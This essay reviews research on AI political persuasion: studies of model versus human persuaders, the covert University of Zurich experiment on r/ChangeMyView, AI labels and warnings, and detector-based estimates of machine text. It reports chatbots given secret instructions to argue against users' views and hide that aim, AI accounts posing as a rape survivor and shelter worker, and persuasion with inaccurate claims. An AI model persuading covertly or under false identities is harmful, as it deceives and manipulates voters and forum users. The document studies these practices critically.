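In text conversations, current models change people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or a model. People's support for a British policy was about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale after they discussed it with a model than after a neutral chat. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised support by 8 points, and professional canvassers by 7. In a test with real money, a model increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as canvassers did, though their firm had collected for the charity for years.

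The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Most of the effect faded, and five to ten months later support was only 2 points higher.

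Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved support for one such policy by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

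The covert version raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations. About 40% of its users never came across the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Users still rated this version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

A text detector would have been useless here because everyone knew that a model wrote the replies, and only the instruction was secret. The small effect is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into conversations on other topics, but it is weak evidence about accounts that join existing political arguments.

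### The University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted machine-written replies in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. Users there post opinions for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. According to the researchers' abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), one model drafted 16 replies to each post, another chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner before it went online.

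The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, the models were given only the post. For personalised replies, they were also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's earlier posts. For replies in the forum's own style, the researchers trained a model on comments that had won deltas. Generic replies won a delta 17% of the time, personalised replies 18% and forum-style replies 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies.

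These figures probably overstate the models' advantage over people. The human rate covers ordinary replies, while each machine reply had been chosen over 15 others. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. Invented life stories may have helped some of the accounts persuade people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* counts more than 1,700 comments and quotes accounts that posed as a male rape survivor, a Black man and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The profiling made no clear difference, since 17% and 18% are well within each other's margins of error.

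According to the researchers, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, though some may have suspected it without saying so. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the forum's moderators learned about the experiment from the researchers. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said it hadn't known about it, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

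The main ethical objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had damaged the forum, whose members may no longer trust that they are talking to people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone.

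The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but called the risks minimal and said it couldn't block publication. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers later decided not to publish.

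The claim of unfeasibility is only partly convincing. Velez and colleagues also studied covert persuasion, but their participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded. A chatbot also isn't a public forum, so their design couldn't have completely replaced the Reddit experiment. But it does show that researchers can hide an experiment's details from people who have agreed to take part.

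### Does a label weaken the message?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested one argument for labelling machine-written text, that readers who know its origin will be harder to persuade. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and neither label made a significant difference. The AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points either way, so it could have a small effect, but hardly enough to protect readers.

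Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which readers judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. But people can think poorly of an argument and still move towards its conclusion. In another experiment in the survey, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Labels might therefore hurt the reputation of honest writers who are wrongly flagged, without making correctly labelled propaganda any less effective.

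Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign:

| What participants saw | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

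The instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Nearly everyone knew that they were talking to a chatbot, with or without a label, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the AI label failed for this reason. That reason can't explain the American result, because only 31% of the readers without a label thought an AI had written the message. Perhaps readers of a well-argued message don't care much who wrote it.

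A general warning may work nearly as well as disclosing the actual instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people before a conversation that somebody can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference. A platform could show a general warning without knowing who runs a chatbot or what its instructions are.

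Warnings don't always help, though. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them, and some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. People may find it harder to resist a chatbot that agrees with them than one that argues against them.

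If an AI label doesn't weaken a message, a law requiring labels gives little protection against persuasion. Such a law could still help readers who have other reasons to want to know whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators also require chatbots to disclose their purpose, much as EU rules require political advertisements to name their sponsor. Somebody running a secret campaign would ignore this requirement, but authorities could then act on the violation without having to prove whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

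### Estimating how much of a debate is machine-written

An overseer can estimate the amount of machine text without deciding who wrote any particular message. If *p* is the share of machine text, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of texts flagged, rightly or wrongly, is

*q* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Suppose the city's detector flags 600 of the 10,000 comments, or 6%. The estimate depends heavily on the error rates:

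| Detection rate | False positive rate | Estimated share of machine text |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 2% | 6.9% |
| 60% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 2% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 4.0% |

The estimate would be zero at a false positive rate of 6% and negative at 7%, which means at least one of the three rates is wrong for these comments.

A detector can give a useful estimate of how many comments in a collection are machine-written even if its individual flags are unreliable. With a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%, about 690 comments are machine-written, but 186 of the 600 flagged comments (31%) were written by people. The city could publish the estimate, but it shouldn't delete the flagged comments.

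Comparing the share of machine-written text between countries requires separate error rates for each language. Without them, mistakes would be most likely in languages where detectors are least well tested. Suppose machines wrote 5% of the political posts in two countries, and a detector catches 60% of them in both. If its false positive rate is 1% in one language and 5% in the other, it flags about 4% of posts in the first country and nearly 8% in the second. A newspaper that compared the raw figures would report about twice as much machine text in the second country, even though the true shares are the same.

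Collecting more comments doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't make the estimate of the false positive rate more precise. If the city measured its 2% false positive rate on 391 human texts, the number Ozaman used for Kazakh, the true rate could be from about 0.9% to 4%. The estimated share of machine text would then range from 3.6% to 8.6%.

Another method estimates the share of machine-written text in a collection without classifying each text. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 10% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 2% of a collection's sentences, the same formula gives a machine share of 11%, even though the word doesn't prove that any particular writer used AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) uses the frequencies of many words together. In tests on mixtures with a known share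 of machine text, the error was less than 2.4 percentage points for reviews of conference papers and 3.3 for press releases. Estimates based on RADAR and DetectGPT stayed almost constant whatever the true share was.

Liang's method needs human text from before ChatGPT and machine text of the same kind, but no trained detector, so it could be practical in languages that lack a good one. Word counts would be less stable, though, in languages whose words take many endings. An error of 2.4 percentage points is too large to reliably measure the share of machine-written text in a debate where that share is only 1% or 2%.

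### Reddit and American campaigns

Most published estimates of machine text in political debate are raw flag rates, meaning the share of texts a detector flags, uncorrected for its errors. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran Fast-DetectGPT on comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. The detector flagged at most 1.28% of r/politics comments in any month. The highest monthly share in any of the communities was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023.

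La Cava and colleagues chose a strict threshold and left out comments shorter than 250 tokens, which removed about three-quarters of the 38 million they had collected. These choices reduce false positives, but the result doesn't cover the short comments that make up most of the debate. The detector may also have missed many machine-generated comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was the only model whose text Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect in Reddit comments. Nobody can work out the detection rate that the formula requires without knowing which models people used.

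The figure for r/teenagers could instead be too high. La Cava and colleagues attribute it to young people's early adoption of AI and describe the rate as consistently high across all the periods they analysed. Those periods began in January 2022, so if the rate was already high before ChatGPT's release that November, false positives are a more likely explanation than early adoption.

The largest count for election campaigns comes from *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). The researchers collected websites, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of American candidates between 2023 and 2025, starting from a list of 12,977 names. Pangram flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples when "mixed" verdicts were counted as AI. Under the same rule, it flagged 1.4% to 2.8% of the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays. If its false positive rate on campaign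 text were similar and its detection rate were 90%, the corrected share would be between 5.5% and 7%.

The flag rate was higher on X (8.2%) than on campaign websites (7.5%), but posts on X averaged only 125 tokens, and detectors make more errors on short texts, so false positives could account for the whole difference. Gueorguieva and colleagues left out non-English text, so their figures don't cover campaigning in Spanish.

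The campaign websites contained only one statement about AI content, and a sample of 505 posts on X with images that a model had classified as AI-generated contained none. Candidates in states with laws on AI in elections didn't use measurably less AI content overall. Those laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, so the campaigns didn't necessarily break them. For example, a candidate who has a chatbot write an accurate biography usually doesn't have to disclose it.

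### Accounts, providers and sponsors

Even an accurate estimate of the amount of machine text can't show whether it comes from many independent people or one organiser. On Reddit, a small fraction of users often posted most of the machine text that La Cava and colleagues detected, which is another reason to judge whole accounts instead of single comments. A platform can also see when accounts were created, where people log in from and which accounts act together, and these records don't depend on how well a model writes. But a language school whose students all post from one building could look like a coordinated campaign, so somebody still has to investigate.

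AI companies can see users' instructions as well as the resulting text. If a lobbyist asked a chatbot for 500 complaints from invented residents, the provider's records would contain the request. Some providers publish reports on misuse, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite one by Anthropic from September 2026 when discussing covert influence operations that converse with the public. Such reports cover only what a company detects on its own service and chooses to publish. The Zurich researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have seen part of the work, but Llama is an open-weight model, so its developer, Meta, can't see what people do with it outside Meta's own services.

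Provider reports are also of little use if the provider is the one doing the persuading. Velez and colleagues propose independent audits, in which outsiders regularly send a chatbot the same questions and check the answers for new political content. Auditors would probably detect a crude change quickly, but an instruction that applies only to certain users would be harder to detect because the auditors would have to resemble those users.

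Outside researchers can check a platform's claims only if they can get its data. Public collections of posts, like the one La Cava and colleagues used, don't include the login records that could link several accounts to one person. Private messages are even harder to get. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps such as WhatsApp, where neither researchers nor election authorities can normally read what voters receive.

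Spending records can identify a sponsor, but they don't reliably show what a campaign wrote with AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, and detectors flagged nothing from 48% of them. Many of the tools were for organising calls or contacting voters. A campaign that used a free chatbot would have had no payment to report.

There seems to be little published evidence on how well any of these approaches works outside English. In principle, they depend on language in different ways:

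| Evidence | What should carry over | What each language still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Account behaviour | Login and timing patterns | Moderators who can read the posts |
| Provider records | The link between a request and an account | Staff or software that can recognise abusive requests |
| Platform data | Counts of accounts and links between them | Separate error rates for any text detector |
| Disclosure of sponsors | The legal duty, where one exists | Local authorities able to enforce it |
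| Chatbot audits | The method of repeating questions | A full set of tests, since a hidden instruction may apply in only one language |

Kazakh has no well-tested commercial detector, so a Kazakh election authority would probably learn more from account records than from the wording of posts. But the authority would depend on foreign platforms to share those records and to employ people who understand Kazakh.

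Fact-checkers often have to judge an article quickly, without access to such records. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes part of a browser extension with over 140,000 users. It shows a machine-text score next to other information, such as whether fact-checkers have already debunked a claim or listed a website as unreliable. This is sensible because the score alone is weak evidence.

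Milner and colleagues describe an interface that also works in Arabic, Greek and Japanese, but the text detector was trained on English, Spanish and Russian and tested on six related European languages. A journalist checking an Arabic article could therefore get a percentage with no known error rate. Milner and colleagues also write that the detector is meant to detect only machine text with a malicious purpose, such as spreading misinformation. A detector can't reliably infer purpose from wording, because an honest campaigner and a fraudster could publish the same paragraph.

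### Deception, coordination and authorship

Some of the evidence supports rules against deception and coordination that apply whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Invented rape survivors would deceive a forum just as much if a person had made them up, and a lobbyist could pay people to write 500 false complaints. Gallegos and colleagues also found that messages were about equally persuasive whether readers were told that a person or an AI had written them.

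Rules against machine-generated text would also affect many honest people. A resident who speaks little English may need a chatbot to take part in a public consultation on bus fares. In American elections, challengers' campaigns used more AI content than incumbents' campaigns, so restrictions would affect challengers slightly more.

A community that looks for machine authorship can become more suspicious of human work. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members judge together whether media are real. The odds that members mistook a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. They also became better at recognising AI items, probably because they were labelling more items as AI overall. The study isn't specifically about text, but members of a forum that encouraged them to report machine-written comments could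 also start mistaking more human comments for AI.

The argument for caring whether a machine wrote a message is that machines change what one persuader can do. Hackenburg and colleagues' model lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. A rule against false identities wouldn't cover a chatbot that is open about what it is and who sponsors it, but sends each voter dozens of claims in a few minutes, some of them false. Participants in the Hackenburg experiments were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose would help, and limiting how much it can send might too.

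Authorship also matters where people come to talk to each other. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView wrote that people "do not come here to discuss their views with AI". An honest machine-written argument would still break that forum's rules, and its members are entitled to such rules. Enforcing them with a text detector alone would again risk wrongly flagging people who write formally or in a second language.

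For most political debate, deception and coordination are the better targets. They account for most of the harm in secret machine persuasion, and overseers can look for them without judging anyone's prose. In the bus-fare consultation, the city could confirm that each comment comes from a real resident and then count it, whether or not a chatbot helped to write it. This would exclude the lobbyist's invented residents but keep the people who needed help with their English. Residents would lose their anonymity, which may not matter much for bus fares but could stop people from commenting on the police.
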